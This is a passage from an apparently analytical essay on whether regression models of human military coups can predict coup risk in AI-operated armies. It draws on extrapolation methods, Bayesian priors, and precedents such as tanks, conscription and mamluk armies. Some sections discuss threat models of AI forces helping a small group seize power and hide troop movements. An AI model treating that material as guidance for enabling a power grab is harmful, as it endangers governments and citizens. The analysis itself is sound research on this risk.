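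*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014), a paper on applying causal findings from one population to another, calls a quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the analyst's assumptions and imply the same distribution of the data must also give the same value for that quantity. The models in the table imply the same distribution of the data but different risks for AI forces, so the risk in an AI force is not identifiable. This problem is separate from the imprecision caused by having few coups. Firth's method can produce a finite estimate for a feature that appears in the data but never alongside a coup. It can't do so here, because no row has A = 1. The information matrix therefore contains a row of zeros, its determinant is zero for every choice of coefficients, and the penalty cannot favour one value of c over another.

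Leaving A out of the equation means assuming that c and d are both zero. An analyst who enters a country with an AI force and rival units into the human model will get 1.5%, perhaps with a narrow range, but that range covers only the uncertainty about a and b.

If A becomes the share of military tasks that AI systems do, partial automation will eventually give it some values above zero. Suppose that a few countries reach 2%, and that a regression estimates that this raises their log-odds of a coup by 0.01, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.06, which would be remarkably precise. Extrapolating to a fully automated force multiplies these figures by 50, giving a shift of 0.5 with a range from −2 to 3. For a country that starts at 2.5%, the risk is then somewhere between 0.35% and 34%, and even this range assumes that the effect on the log-odds is linear from 2% to 100% automation.

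### Measuring the distance from the data

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) examines what happens when researchers apply a model to cases unlike the ones they fitted it to. An equation gives a prediction for any input. If it predicts an extra $1,000 in annual pay for one more year of education, it also predicts an extra $50,000 for fifty more years. The confidence interval widens for cases further from the data, but it is still calculated on the assumption that the equation has the right form for those cases.

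If two models fit about equally well at the centre of the data, their predictions for a case can differ by up to (L₁ + L₂) times the distance of that case from the centre, where L₁ and L₂ are the models' steepest possible slopes. So the further away the case is, the more the answer can depend on the researcher's choice of model. The researcher can check that choice within the range of the data, but not beyond it.

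King and Zeng test whether a case is too far from the data by checking whether it lies outside the data's convex hull. With one variable, the convex hull is the range between the smallest and largest observed values. With two, it is the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around the data points, and the idea extends to any number of variables. Computing the hull for many variables is too slow to be practical, so King and Zeng use an easier, equivalent check. A case is inside the hull if some set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1 makes the weighted average of the rows of data equal to that case. Ordinary linear-programming software can check this in seconds.

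They applied the test to a widely used data set on state failure. A hypothetical Poland that turned autocratic in 1990 lies within the hull, because the data include autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways. A hypothetical Canada that turned autocratic in 1996 lies outside it. When they switched all 5,814 country-years from full democracy to autocracy or the reverse, only 28.4% of the hypothetical cases fell inside. For decades, political scientists had been estimating the effects of democracy mostly by extrapolation.

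An AI force fails the test in any country. It has A = 1, but every row in the data has A = 0, so every weighted average of the rows also has A = 0. The data may cover Poland and Canada to different degrees, but no country with an AI force is inside the hull.

King and Zeng add a second measure for cases where the hull test is misleading. For each variable, it divides the gap between the case and a row of the data by the variable's range in the data, then averages the results. The observed range of A is zero, so the distance is undefined. An analyst could use the possible range of 0 to 1 instead. In a model with ten predictors, an AI force that matched some human army on the other nine would then be only 0.1 away from it, which counts as nearby by the rule of thumb in their democracy example. But this average gives replacing an army's soldiers no more weight than a change in the trade balance.

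Both measures cover only the variables the analyst has included. If the analyst leaves out A, Belgium with an AI force has the same values as Belgium without one, so it passes.

King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply to their critics Sambanis and Michaelides, who had proposed other measures. They accept that their own measures may be too cautious if the critics' assumptions are true, but object that nobody can test those assumptions with observational data. Similarly, someone who knew that automation left the plotters' decisions unchanged could predict coups in an AI force from the human data, even though such a prediction fails the hull test, but that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the coup data.

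### Conditions for carrying a result across

Pearl and Bareinboim try to say exactly what one would need to know. They complain that researchers like to list threats to generalising and seldom state the assumptions that would permit it, partly because an explicit assumption attracts criticism. Their opening example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

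P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

where the sum runs over the values of z. The star marks the target, New York, and do(x) means that somebody sets x deliberately, as in an experiment. Here z is age. The analyst takes the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weights it by that group's share of New York.

The same formula can be applied to the invented coup rates used earlier for counterbalancing. With counterbalancing, the yearly risk was 4% in fragile countries and 0.5% in stable ones, and without it 8% and 1%. If half of all countries are fragile, counterbalancing lowers the average yearly risk from 4.5% to 2.25%. In a region where only a fifth are fragile, it lowers the risk from 2.4% to 1.2%, so it prevents about half as many coups per country as in the first case.

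The calculation depends on four things. The rates must reflect the effect of counterbalancing, rather than which leaders choose it. We must know how common fragile countries are in the target region. The effect within fragile countries must be the same in both places, and likewise within stable ones. Finally, every value of z that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, a requirement called support. If z marks whether a country has an AI force, then every country in the target has one and no country in the source does. The source therefore provides no rate for the target countries, and the formula reduces to that unknown rate.

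Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions with a diagram that has arrows from causes to effects and a marker wherever the two populations might differ. If age has a marker, the results need to be reweighted by age. If a marker points directly at the outcome, reweighting can't remove the difference, and the effect can be learned only from the target population's own data. If every part of the diagram has a marker, nothing can be learned about one population from the other.

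For a human leader over AI units, a marker has to point at the coup attempt, because the soldiers whose consent an attempt used to need are gone. The diagram for autonomous weapons under human officers could have fewer markers. If the original finding came from an experiment, a difference in who adopts a safeguard would do no harm, because randomising removes the influence of that choice. Coup regressions don't come from experiments, so for them it matters a good deal whether a dictator or a procurement office adopts the safeguard.

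Data on human armies might still apply to AI-operated ones if automation affects coups only through something that also varies among human armies. One candidate is the number of people plotters must win over. Suppose human armies have a yearly coup risk of 8% where plotters need fewer than fifty people, 3% where they need fifty to five hundred, and 1% where they need more. If twenty people control all the AI units around a capital, the analyst would estimate a yearly risk of 8%. The analyst can make this estimate without observing an AI coup, because an inspector can count the controllers in advance.

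Comparing coups by how many people the plotters had to win over is the most promising route the formal theory offers. But Powell and Thyne's list doesn't record this number, so somebody would have to collect it, probably from memoirs and trial records. The number may also not be comparable between human and AI armies. In Ghana in 1981, thousands of soldiers could have fought the ten who staged the coup and chose not to. Ten people who control an AI force may face no such soldiers.

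Pearl and Bareinboim's second example describes the same problem. The trial records language skill, which doesn't affect how people respond to treatment but is correlated with age, which nobody has measured. New Yorkers may reach a given level of skill at a different age from people in Los Angeles. If so, results by skill level do not carry over, even though results by age would. The recorded data can't show whether skill is only a stand-in or a real cause, and the two cases require different formulas. A count of rival units is a stand-in of this kind, because it doesn't show whether the units run the same software.

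Political methodologists distinguish four ways a result can fail to generalise, and AI forces raise all of them. The population may differ, for example if the first countries to automate are richer than the typical country with a coup. The treatment may differ, since a second software supplier is not the same as a presidential guard. The outcome may differ if the worry is a self-coup or a refusal to defend the government. The context, meaning a background condition that was constant throughout the study, may also differ. Whether something counts as population or context depends on the data. Analysts can reweight for wealth because it varies among the countries in the coup tables, but they cannot reweight for automation, which does not vary in those tables.

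Findings from one period may also not hold in another. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that social scientists combine findings from different years by assuming that other things have stayed equal, and that the spread of the internet has made this assumption untenable. In his view, findings go out of date faster when the thing they describe is changing fast. That would weaken a forecast of next decade's coups in human armies even if AI replaced no soldiers.

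### Bounds, and what it takes to narrow them

The economist Charles Manski approached such questions by starting from the data alone and adding assumptions one at a time. King and Zeng report that he showed estimates between observed values need only continuity (no sudden jumps), while estimates outside the region the data cover need further assumptions.

Suppose a tenth of the world's countries have AI forces and the rest keep their usual coup risk of 2.5%. The human armies contribute 0.9 × 2.5%, or 2.25 percentage points, to the worldwide rate, and the AI forces contribute between 0 and 10 points. The worldwide rate therefore lies between 2.25% and 12.25%, a range whose width equals the share of countries without data. For AI forces alone that share is 100%, so their coup risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

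The next table narrows the range for an AI force with rival units, whose human counterpart has a risk of 1.5%.

| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| The AI force is at least as coup-prone as the human army | 1.5% to 100% |
| Its log-odds differ from the human army's by no more than 2 | 0.2% to 10% |
| Both | 1.5% to 10% |

Each assumption needs its own defence. One is that an AI force is at least as coup-prone as a human army. Forethought's argument that AI removes plotters' need for human cooperation supports this. But a force whose shared model reliably refused to join a coup would be less coup-prone than any human army, and the assumption rules that out.

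The limit of 2 is harder to justify. One could instead base the limit on how much human armies differ from one another. The recent gap between sub-Saharan Africa (8% a year) and everywhere else (0.2%) is about 3.8 in the log-odds. Allowing AI forces to differ from human ones by that much would give a range from about 0.03% to 41% a year. It is hard to see why replacing the soldiers should matter less than moving from one region to another.

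Rival units protect an AI force only if b + d is negative. With b at −0.5, the analyst must therefore assume that d is below 0.5, meaning that automation does not cancel or reverse the effect of rival units. This assumption is weaker than one about the effect's exact size, so methodologists often treat carrying over the sign as the realistic goal. Many researchers would instead set d to zero without saying so, by leaving the interaction out of the model. Rival units would then multiply the odds of a coup by 0.61 in every kind of force, though the risk itself would remain unknown. Pearl and Bareinboim note that assuming away interactions permits transfers that their general method does not allow, but whether rival units work differently when machines staff them is the question in dispute.

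A wide range of risk estimates can still be enough for a decision. Suppose that a safeguard halves the coup risk in an AI force, and that a government would adopt it to avoid at least 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. The safeguard is then worth having if the annual risk is above 0.2%, which is true throughout the range from 1.5% to 10%. The government can therefore decide without narrowing the range, but it does need to know that the safeguard halves the risk, and data on human coups cannot establish that for machines.

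### Priors without cases

Bayesian statistics appears to get around the lack of data on such armies, because it always gives an answer. Before looking at the data, the analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of a coefficient. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data under each value to give the posterior, which is what the analyst should believe after seeing the data.

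For c and d the likelihood is the same at every value, so multiplying by it changes nothing. Provided that the analyst's beliefs about them did not depend on a and b, the posterior is the prior. Take three analysts who study the same 6,153 country-years and agree that a human army with rival units has a risk of 1.5%. All of them are unsure how far automation shifts the log-odds, and each uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One centres it on 0, one on +2 and one on −2. Their average estimates for an AI force are about 2.4%, 14% and 0.35%, and no quantity of human coups would bring them closer together. (The analyst who expects no shift gets more than 1.5% because of the uncertainty, as in King and Zeng's correction for rare events.)

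Human data contain information about how much armies vary, and a hierarchical model can use it. The model treats each region's or country's coefficient as a draw from a common distribution, estimates the spread of that distribution, and predicts a new member from it. This works reasonably well for a new state. When South Sudan became independent in 2011, a forecaster could treat it as one more poor country with an army of former rebels. Applying the model to AI forces means assuming that they are one more draw from the distribution of human armies. Slough and Tyson (2024) argue in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* that combining evidence from many places and times requires a fuller understanding of research than reading each study by itself. Combining the human evidence is a problem for AI forces because every place and time has the same value of A.

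Observing no cases also tells us less than observing cases without events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* deals with events that could happen but have not happened yet, such as a death on an airline that has never had one. A common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on an event's probability at about 3/n after n trials without the event. For an airline with a million flights and no fatal accidents, the limit is about three fatal accidents per million flights. The rule gives no limit when n = 0, as it is for AI-operated militaries.

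Even a few observations can greatly reduce disagreement between analysts. Suppose one analyst's prior is equivalent to having seen one coup in 40 force-years, or 2.5%, and another's is equivalent to one coup in two, or 50%. After 40 real force-years without a coup, the first estimate is 1 in 80 and the second is 1 in 42, so a twentyfold disagreement has become roughly twofold. Before any AI force exists, the disagreement stays at twentyfold. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises analysts to be candid rather than conservative, which means putting everything they know into the prior and reporting the full uncertainty. This is sensible for AI forces too, as long as readers understand that the resulting percentage is a judgement and not a finding from coup data.

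### Events that have never occurred

Statisticians sometimes estimate the probability of something that has never happened. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) calculates the chance that a single vote decides an American presidential election. For a close election like 1992, the estimate is about 1 in 10 million, varying roughly tenfold between states.

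One vote decides a national election only if the voter's state is tied without that vote and the state then decides the national result. The chance of a tie can be estimated by forecasting the state's vote share from polls, economic growth, past results and similar information. It is roughly the height of the forecast's probability curve at 50%, divided by the number of voters. Suppose a state has 4 million voters and the forecast gives a candidate 51%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The height of the curve at 50% is about 9.7, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 410,000. If a tied state has a 5% chance of deciding the election, one vote decides it about once in 8 million such elections.

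Statisticians can estimate the probability of a tied election from past results because a tie is extreme only in its consequences. A vote share of exactly 50% lies well inside the data, since states have recorded shares on both sides of it in many elections. Gelman and colleagues criticise earlier calculations that assumed people vote as if by tossing coins. They compare their approach to studies of space shuttle safety and DNA matching, in which estimates from related data did better than purely theoretical ones.

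Precursors, the more common events that lead up to a rare one, are another kind of related data. *Estimating treatment effects on rates of rare events using precursor data* (2019), a post on the Columbia statistics blog, discusses a question from a reader who works on early childhood programmes. Some outcomes these programmes are meant to prevent, such as sudden infant death, are so rare that a study may not include a single case. Researchers who know what tends to precede such a death can measure that instead. For human coups, the precursors include plots, mutinies and refused orders.

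An analyst could break down the risk of a coup in an AI force the same way. Somebody must be able to direct enough units, that person must decide to try, and the units must obey. With invented probabilities of 20%, 2% and 50%, the yearly risk is 0.2%. Inspectors could study who can direct the units, engineers could test whether the units obey, and human history offers some evidence of how often people with such an opportunity take it. A coup regression gives none of these probabilities directly because its coefficients combine all three.

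Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier events happening. Gelman and colleagues account for this. Utah votes strongly Republican, so if Utah is tied, the Democrat is probably winning easily elsewhere and Utah's result won't matter. In an AI force, the dependence probably runs the other way. A leader is more likely to attempt a coup after finding out that the units will obey, so the chance that they obey in an actual attempt could be far above the 50% suggested by tests on random days. At 90%, the risk in the example almost doubles.

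### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel described the underlying difficulty, which he calls the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. A scientist who wants to use rats to find out whether a chemical harms people needs to know that rats and people respond alike, but a scientist who already knew how people respond wouldn't need the rats. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* because he thinks many of the difficulties in research on large language models concern the limits of extrapolation.

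Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms instead of outcomes. The scientist works out how the chemical harms the animal, step by step, then checks whether the steps most likely to differ are the same in people. Early steps often need no checking if every route to the harm passes through a later one. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on maize and peanuts, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, which break down the poison's dangerous product much more effectively. Researchers can examine this step in human liver tissue without exposing anyone to the poison, and in this respect people resemble rats more than mice.

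A coup also has steps. Someone wants power, judges that an attempt would succeed, and gets armed units to act. The rest of the force then resists or stands aside. Every coup must pass through the last two steps, so by Steel's method those are the ones to compare between human and AI forces. The circle is not closed in this sense, because a government can make the comparison before any AI force has attempted a coup. It can examine who controls its AI units, what their designers trained them to do and how they respond to an unlawful order in an exercise.

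For a human leader over AI units, though, the comparison counts against applying models of human coups, because human soldiers and AI units differ at the steps every coup must go through. Where human officers command autonomous weapons, the mechanisms are closer to those of a human coup, since the plotters still need other officers to stand aside. AI in command posts falls somewhere between these cases.

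The aflatoxin researchers knew in some detail how the poison works in rats, but political scientists still disagree about whether a human coup is more like a battle, an election or a coordination game. Even in the better cases, an analyst who doesn't know how human coups work cannot check whether machine coups would work the same way.

Testing an AI force can also lead back to the circle, because evidence good enough to justify applying the human coefficient to its units would largely replace that coefficient. Suppose testers learned enough about a particular AI force to show that its units respond to rival forces just as human soldiers do. They could then work out the effect of rival forces from those responses, without the human coefficient. Steel wants to allow for extrapolation between populations that differ in some relevant ways, and that remains possible for the leader's own decision,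 which is still made by a human.

An AI force could also be designed to resemble a human army to some extent. The American government took a similar approach in 1994, when it sold radio licences under auction rules that economists had tested on people in laboratories. The results matched the economists' expectations, partly because the government could run the real auction by the rules they had tested. The designers of an AI force could require separate human officers, each with their own chain of command, to release each unit's weapons. A plotter would then again have to win over several people who might refuse or inform on him. Evidence from human coups would apply to those officers for as long as the machines could not act without them.

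## Do past changes in how armies are equipped and manned offer a precedent?

Since 1950, armoured vehicles have taken over work that foot soldiers used to do, many states have abolished the draft, and some rulers have hired foreigners to guard them. If the statistical patterns of coups stayed much the same through these changes, they might also hold for AI-operated militaries. The closest case on record is mechanisation, an army's reliance on tanks and other armoured vehicles relative to its number of soldiers.

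### Tanks and coups

Tanks could make coups more likely or less likely. In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) consider Singh's three models of a coup and get different answers. If a coup is like a battle, tanks help the plotters, as in Chile in 1973, when tanks shelled the presidential palace. If it is like an election, tanks make a coup less likely because new equipment keeps officers content, which is why the political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys". If it is like a coordination game, tanks could have either effect. A column of them around the ministries might convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, but fear of tanks firing on tanks might deter officers from starting one.

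To find out, they counted armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers in each country from 1979 to 2019. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Elizabeth Saunders had already done this for odd-numbered years up to 2001, and Choulis and colleagues continued the series, filling each even year with the average of the years on either side. They then added one and took the logarithm. They matched these scores to Powell and Thyne's coup attempts, producing the 6,153 country-years and 155 coup years of the earlier examples. Logistic regressions gave these coefficients on mechanisation:

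| Predictors besides mechanisation | Country-years | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last coup | 6,126 | −0.477 | 0.114 |
| Also regime type, population, income, growth, military spending | 4,959 | −0.563 | 0.193 |
| Also armed conflict and non-violent campaigns | 4,415 | −0.523 | 0.202 |
| All of these, with random effects for countries | 4,415 | −0.596 | 0.232 |
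| All of these, odd-numbered years only | 2,202 | −0.556 | 0.248 |

In every version of the model, more armour is associated with fewer coup attempts. With all the predictors included and no random effects, the yearly risk of an attempt is 3.5% for an army without armoured vehicles and 1.8% for one with a score of 1.4, or about three vehicles per 100 soldiers. About a quarter of armies score higher than that. At the top of the scale, the risk is around 0.6%. The estimate is imprecise, as expected with so few coups. The 95% range for the coefficient runs from about −0.92 to −0.13, so three vehicles per 100 soldiers could cut the odds of an attempt by anywhere from 16% to 72%.

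The result held when Choulis and colleagues dropped the most mechanised armies and when they used a penalised method designed for rare events. It also held when they controlled for counterbalancing, army size, spending per soldier, colonial history, and foreign and civil wars, and when they accounted for governments that keep their armour in loyal units or near the capital. Another model, which gave the same result, allowed coup risk and mechanisation to affect each other. Endogeneity is probably a smaller problem here than for presidential guards, because states buy tanks mostly in response to foreign threats, recent wars and the example of their allies.

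Mechanisation changes so slowly within a country that Choulis and colleagues did not give each country its own constant in their model. Their estimate therefore rests largely on comparisons between more and less mechanised countries. This weakens the study as a precedent, because it offers much less evidence about what happens when one army changes, which is what a government replacing its soldiers wants to know.

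Adding mechanisation also improves forecasts only slightly. Choulis and colleagues split the data at random into four parts, fitted the model to three, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this ten times. The average AUC was 0.822 with mechanisation and 0.817 without it, and the model without it did better in three of the ten runs. Random splits can put neighbouring years from the same country in both the fitting and the test data, so this does not test how well the model would forecast coups in an unfamiliar kind of army.

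### Why would armour deter officers?

Choulis and colleagues favour an explanation based on the harm a coup can do if it goes wrong. Plotters must work in secret, so they start without knowing how many units will join them. If rival factions clash in the capital, armour makes the fighting bloodier. In Afghanistan in 1990, General Tanai's tank brigade fought a heavy battle in Kabul against the armoured units of a paramilitary police force. Officers dread such fighting because it can split the army and start a civil war.

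Tanks are also hard to hide. They need space, so armies usually keep them outside the capital. Greece moved its armour training unit from Athens to the countryside in 1975. A column driving in from its base warns the other side. In Turkey in 2016, civilians blocked the gates of some bases before the tanks could leave. In Ghana in 1966, the plotters sent infantry rather than tanks against the president's residence to avoid detection. Senior officers also know roughly how many vehicles each unit has, which makes it harder for plotters to bluff that they have already won.

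The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since Choulis and colleagues infer it from the negative coefficient. They argue that the "toys" explanation cannot account for the result because they held military spending constant. But an officer may prefer a new tank to the same money spent on fuel and wages, so contentment with new equipment could still explain part of the result. The paper's finding that mechanisation makes no difference to whether an attempt succeeds helps a little more, since it suggests that armour does not give a decisive advantage to plotters who move first.

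Suppose that the explanation is right, and add the cost of fighting to the plotters' calculation. If an attempt leads to fighting within the army with probability f, and the fighting costs the plotters F whether they win or lose, they act when

pB > (1 − p)L + fF

Suppose the gain B and the loss L are both 10, and f is 40%. If the cost of fighting is 5 with infantry and 15 with tanks, plotters need a 60% chance of success with infantry and an 80% chance with tanks, so some plots that would have gone ahead with infantry do not. Now suppose software that engineers can copy replaces the tank crews, and a factory can repair or replace the vehicles. If the cost of fighting falls to 1, plotters need only a 52% chance, less than with infantry. The explanation for why tanks deter coups thus predicts that unmanned tanks would make coups more tempting.

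Gartzke (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about war in *Blood and robots*. He argues that replacing people with machines reduces the loss of life in fighting, so conflicts will become more frequent but less decisive. Battles between robot armies show which side has the better machines, but they show less about how much each side is willing to endure, because neither loses many people. If the same is true of coups, the losers of a drone battle in the capital might rebuild and try again, where a human faction would have surrendered.

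Fighting during a coup would still cause losses. Advanced vehicles are expensive, copying software does not replace a wrecked one, and officers might worry about leaving the border undefended. Civilians would still live in the capital, but Gartzke expects automation to weaken inhibitions against targeting them, which suggests that their presence would restrain plotters less than it does now.

Small machines would also let plotters move forces without being seen. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones hidden in lorries. A plotter with similar equipment would not need to drive a column of vehicles into the capital. Rival officers would learn little from counting vehicles if a software update could change overnight what those vehicles did. Large ground robots would be as conspicuous as tanks, so whether visibility still deters plotters depends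 on which machines an AI force uses.

The published coefficient points in the opposite direction, but this is an artifact of the measure. It divides vehicles by soldiers, so removing soldiers raises it even if the army buys nothing. An army with 1,000 vehicles and 100,000 soldiers has one vehicle per 100 soldiers and a score of 0.69. If its yearly coup risk is 2.5% and it keeps the vehicles but cuts its soldiers to 1,000, its score rises to 4.6 and the model lowers the risk to 0.3%. With ten soldiers left, the model gives 0.03%. With none, the ratio is undefined. Taken literally, the equation implies that an army of unmanned vehicles under one leader is almost immune to coups, although Forethought regards that arrangement as especially dangerous.

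### Conscripts, foreigners and slaves

Mechanisation changes soldiers' equipment, but rulers have also changed who serves in their armies, in several cases specifically to control whose side the army would take.

Many scholars expected conscription to restrain officers from staging coups, since conscripts will soon be civilians again and would suffer from a coup as civilians do. Choulis (2021), in the doctoral thesis *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, tests this idea on data from 1950 to 2018. In anocracies, governments that mix democratic and authoritarian features, such as contested elections alongside repression, the yearly chance of a coup attempt was about three percentage points higher with conscription than without it. In full democracies and autocracies, conscription went with slightly fewer attempts, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

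In one of the main models, conscription multiplies the odds of a coup attempt by about 2.4 in anocracies and by 0.73 in other countries. Choulis argues that military service builds ties between officers and civilian groups, who then cooperate against a government too weak to satisfy or suppress them. He thinks conscripts mostly follow orders rather than plot. Many of the thousand or more conscripts arrested after the 2016 Turkish attempt claimed they had thought they were on an exercise. His measure is crude because it records only whether a country had a draft, so Spain in 2000, where conscripts made up 2.3% of military personnel, counts the same as a country that drafts most of its army.

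An AI force has no conscripts and no ties of this kind. If Choulis is right about the mechanism, automation could remove one route to a coup in an anocracy, because officers would lose contacts among the groups that want the government gone. But conscripts may also refuse to take part in a coup. Retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961 in an operation led by a Foreign Legion parachute regiment, which consisted mostly of foreign volunteers under French officers. Many French conscripts in Algeria heard President de Gaulle on transistor radios forbidding them to obey the plotters, and did not cooperate. The attempt collapsed within days. Machines that followed their immediate commanders would behave more like the legionnaires than the conscripts.

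Rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners have no local faction to join, but such guards may follow whoever recruits and pays them. In the Comoros, the French mercenary Bob Denard helped Ahmed Abdallah regain the presidency in 1978, and Denard's men then ran the presidential guard. Abdallah was shot dead in his palace in 1989 with Denard present, and the mercenaries held the islands until French troops arrived. A French court later acquitted Denard of murder. The guard had no local loyalties, as intended, but this left the president dependent on its commander. A state that bought its AI units from a foreign company would depend in much the same way on whoever controlled the software.

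The use of slave soldiers was the most thorough attempt to create loyal troops through recruitment and training. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic lands, converted them, and trained them as mamluks, soldiers with no family in the country and a strong bond to the master who had raised and usually freed them. This seemed to solve the problem of an army that might side with local rivals.

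Relying on slave-soldiers for loyalty failed badly in Egypt. *Synopsis of Events* (2022), a chapter in a history of the Mamluk Sultanate, traces that state to a junta that slave-soldiers formed in 1249 against their patron, the ruler al-Salih. In 1250 they killed his son and heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517, and their sultans faced repeated coups, factional fighting, and mutinies when pay was late. Soldiers' loyalty to a master did not pass automatically to his successor. Each new sultan bought soldiers of his own, whom his predecessor's men had reason to resent.

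Slave armies do not seem to have kept the rulers who bought them in power for longer. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings came to rule for longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how the two groups raised armies. European kings depended on landholders for troops and had to bargain with them, which limited royal power but made it more stable. Sultans with slave armies could do without local notables, so no such bargain developed.

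Time in office is not a measure of coups, and the two regions also differed in their rules of succession, their exposure to invasion and much else. Still, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that an army loyal only to the ruler makes the ruler safe. If Blaydes and Chaney are right, much of a ruler's security came from his obligations to people who could have opposed him. A president with an AI force might also feel free to ignore legislators and regional leaders, and by the same argument would be less secure as a result.

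The mamluks' revolts are harder to apply to machines. The mamluks wanted pay, promotion and sometimes the throne, and a machine need not have any of these motives. Engineers could also transfer a machine's obedience to a new president by changing its software, which no sultan could do with his father's guards. But the people able to change the software would then be a new danger, and a president's death could lead to a struggle over the access codes, much as a sultan's death led to fighting between old and new mamluks.

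### Weapons and the survival of rulers

Autocrats can lose power to popular pressure for democracy as well as to coups, and *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) examines whether better weapons help them survive it. The paper traces the spread of 29 military technologies, covering small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters, through all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. These weapons spread faster than economic development, so poor autocracies now have means of repression that much richer states lacked in the past.

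According to ScienceBlog's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, the yearly chance of a democratic transition is about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed. If modern arms cut an autocracy's yearly chance from 2.5% to 1.2%, its chance of becoming a democracy within 25 years would fall from 47% to 26%.

Autocrats who expect unrest may buy more weapons, so Hariri and Wingender used other countries' adoption of each technology as an instrumental variable, giving nearby countries more weight. A neighbour's purchase of helicopters makes a country more likely to acquire them, but should otherwise have little to do with its politics. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) repeated the analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* and found that the main results held when they gave newer weapons more weight or left out any single country,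 decade or region.

Sen and colleagues were less sure about the instrument. Hariri and Wingender had found no significant link between it and national income, trade or war, which supported their assumption that it affected democracy only through weapons. Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument at random 1,000 times to see how often chance produced links as strong as the real ones. This happened once for income and 21 times for wars between states. The instrument may therefore be related to both, in which case some of the apparent effect of weapons could be due to income or war. Sen and colleagues caution that the test is rough because they lacked the computing time to rebuild the instrument for every shuffle.

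Together with the mechanisation study, this work suggests that spending on machines has tended to make incumbents safer from both their officers and their citizens. That would reassure a government worried about its generals but alarm people who fear the government itself. An AI force might continue the trend by giving a ruler more firepower for each person he has to trust. But people had to fire every weapon on Hariri and Wingender's list, and uprisings often succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot. Their estimate therefore combines the power of the weapons with the crews' willingness to use them, and only the power of the weapons would carry over to an AI force.

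The work on drones does not address coups, though drones might seem a better guide to AI forces than tanks or machine guns. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2017) studies which countries acquire drones and does not test whether drones affect coups. Hariri and Wingender's list stops at combat helicopters, while Choulis and colleagues count only ground vehicles and leave air forces to future research.

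Comparing coups in countries with and without armed drones would raise the same selection problem as studies of coup-proofing. Fuhrmann and Horowitz find that democracies and autocracies are more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. Mixed regimes also have more coups to begin with.

### Did the old results hold when armies changed?

Checking whether coup results stayed stable as armies changed requires testing interactions, such as whether slow growth raises coup risk as much in a heavily mechanised army as in a lightly mechanised one. The main models in these studies do not include these tests. In Choulis's thesis, the coefficient on economic growth is −3.55 without the conscription terms and −3.64 with them. This shows that conscription was not distorting the estimated average effect of growth, but not that growth matters equally in conscript and volunteer armies.

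An analyst could split the data in half by level of mechanisation and estimate the effect of growth in each half, but 155 coup years are too few for a useful answer. In the model with all the predictors, the coefficient on growth is −2.8 with a standard error of about 1. Halving the number of coups would raise that error to about 1.4, and the error of the difference between the halves would be about 2. The two coefficients would have to differ by nearly 4 for the usual test to detect a difference. The test would probably miss the difference even if growth mattered a good deal in one half and not at all in the other. In practice the highly mechanised half would contain fewer coups, which would make the error of the difference even larger.

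The evidence is clearer that changes to an army can shift coup risk itself. A moderate level of armour is associated with about half the risk of having none, and conscription is associated with more than twice the odds of a coup attempt in one kind of regime and possibly lower odds in others. If such modest changes can matter this much, analysts have little reason to omit a term for AI from their models. The conscription result also gives them reason not to assume that a new kind of force would shift every country's risk in the same direction.

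Mechanisation is a reasonable precedent for autonomous weapons under human officers, since it also let fewer people wield more firepower while leaving them in command. Even there, it implies a lower risk only if coups remain as bloody and as visible as they are with tanks. It is a much weaker precedent for a leader with no human subordinates. A tank needs a crew of three or four, and the plotters in Turkey and Algiers had to find people to carry out their orders. Conscripts, legionnaires and mamluks differed in how likely they were to refuse, but all of them could. The data cover armies that needed fewer and fewer people for each gun, but none that needed no people at all.

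## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show?

Nobody has seen an army without people, but researchers can already study the kind of software that might run one. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Perhaps a model trained on many memoirs, histories and trial reports will act much as people do when it takes an officer's place. If so, findings about human coups would also apply to AI forces, because training would have copied the motives behind those coups into the model. In the equation with a marker for AI forces, c and d would both be close to zero.

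Coup data cannot test this argument, but other kinds of behaviour can.

### Surveys, experiments and simple games

The easiest test is to run a published experiment on a model and see whether it reproduces the result. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), large replication efforts found that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychological experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Its effects were often larger than the human ones, and it sometimes gave significant results where the original study had found none.

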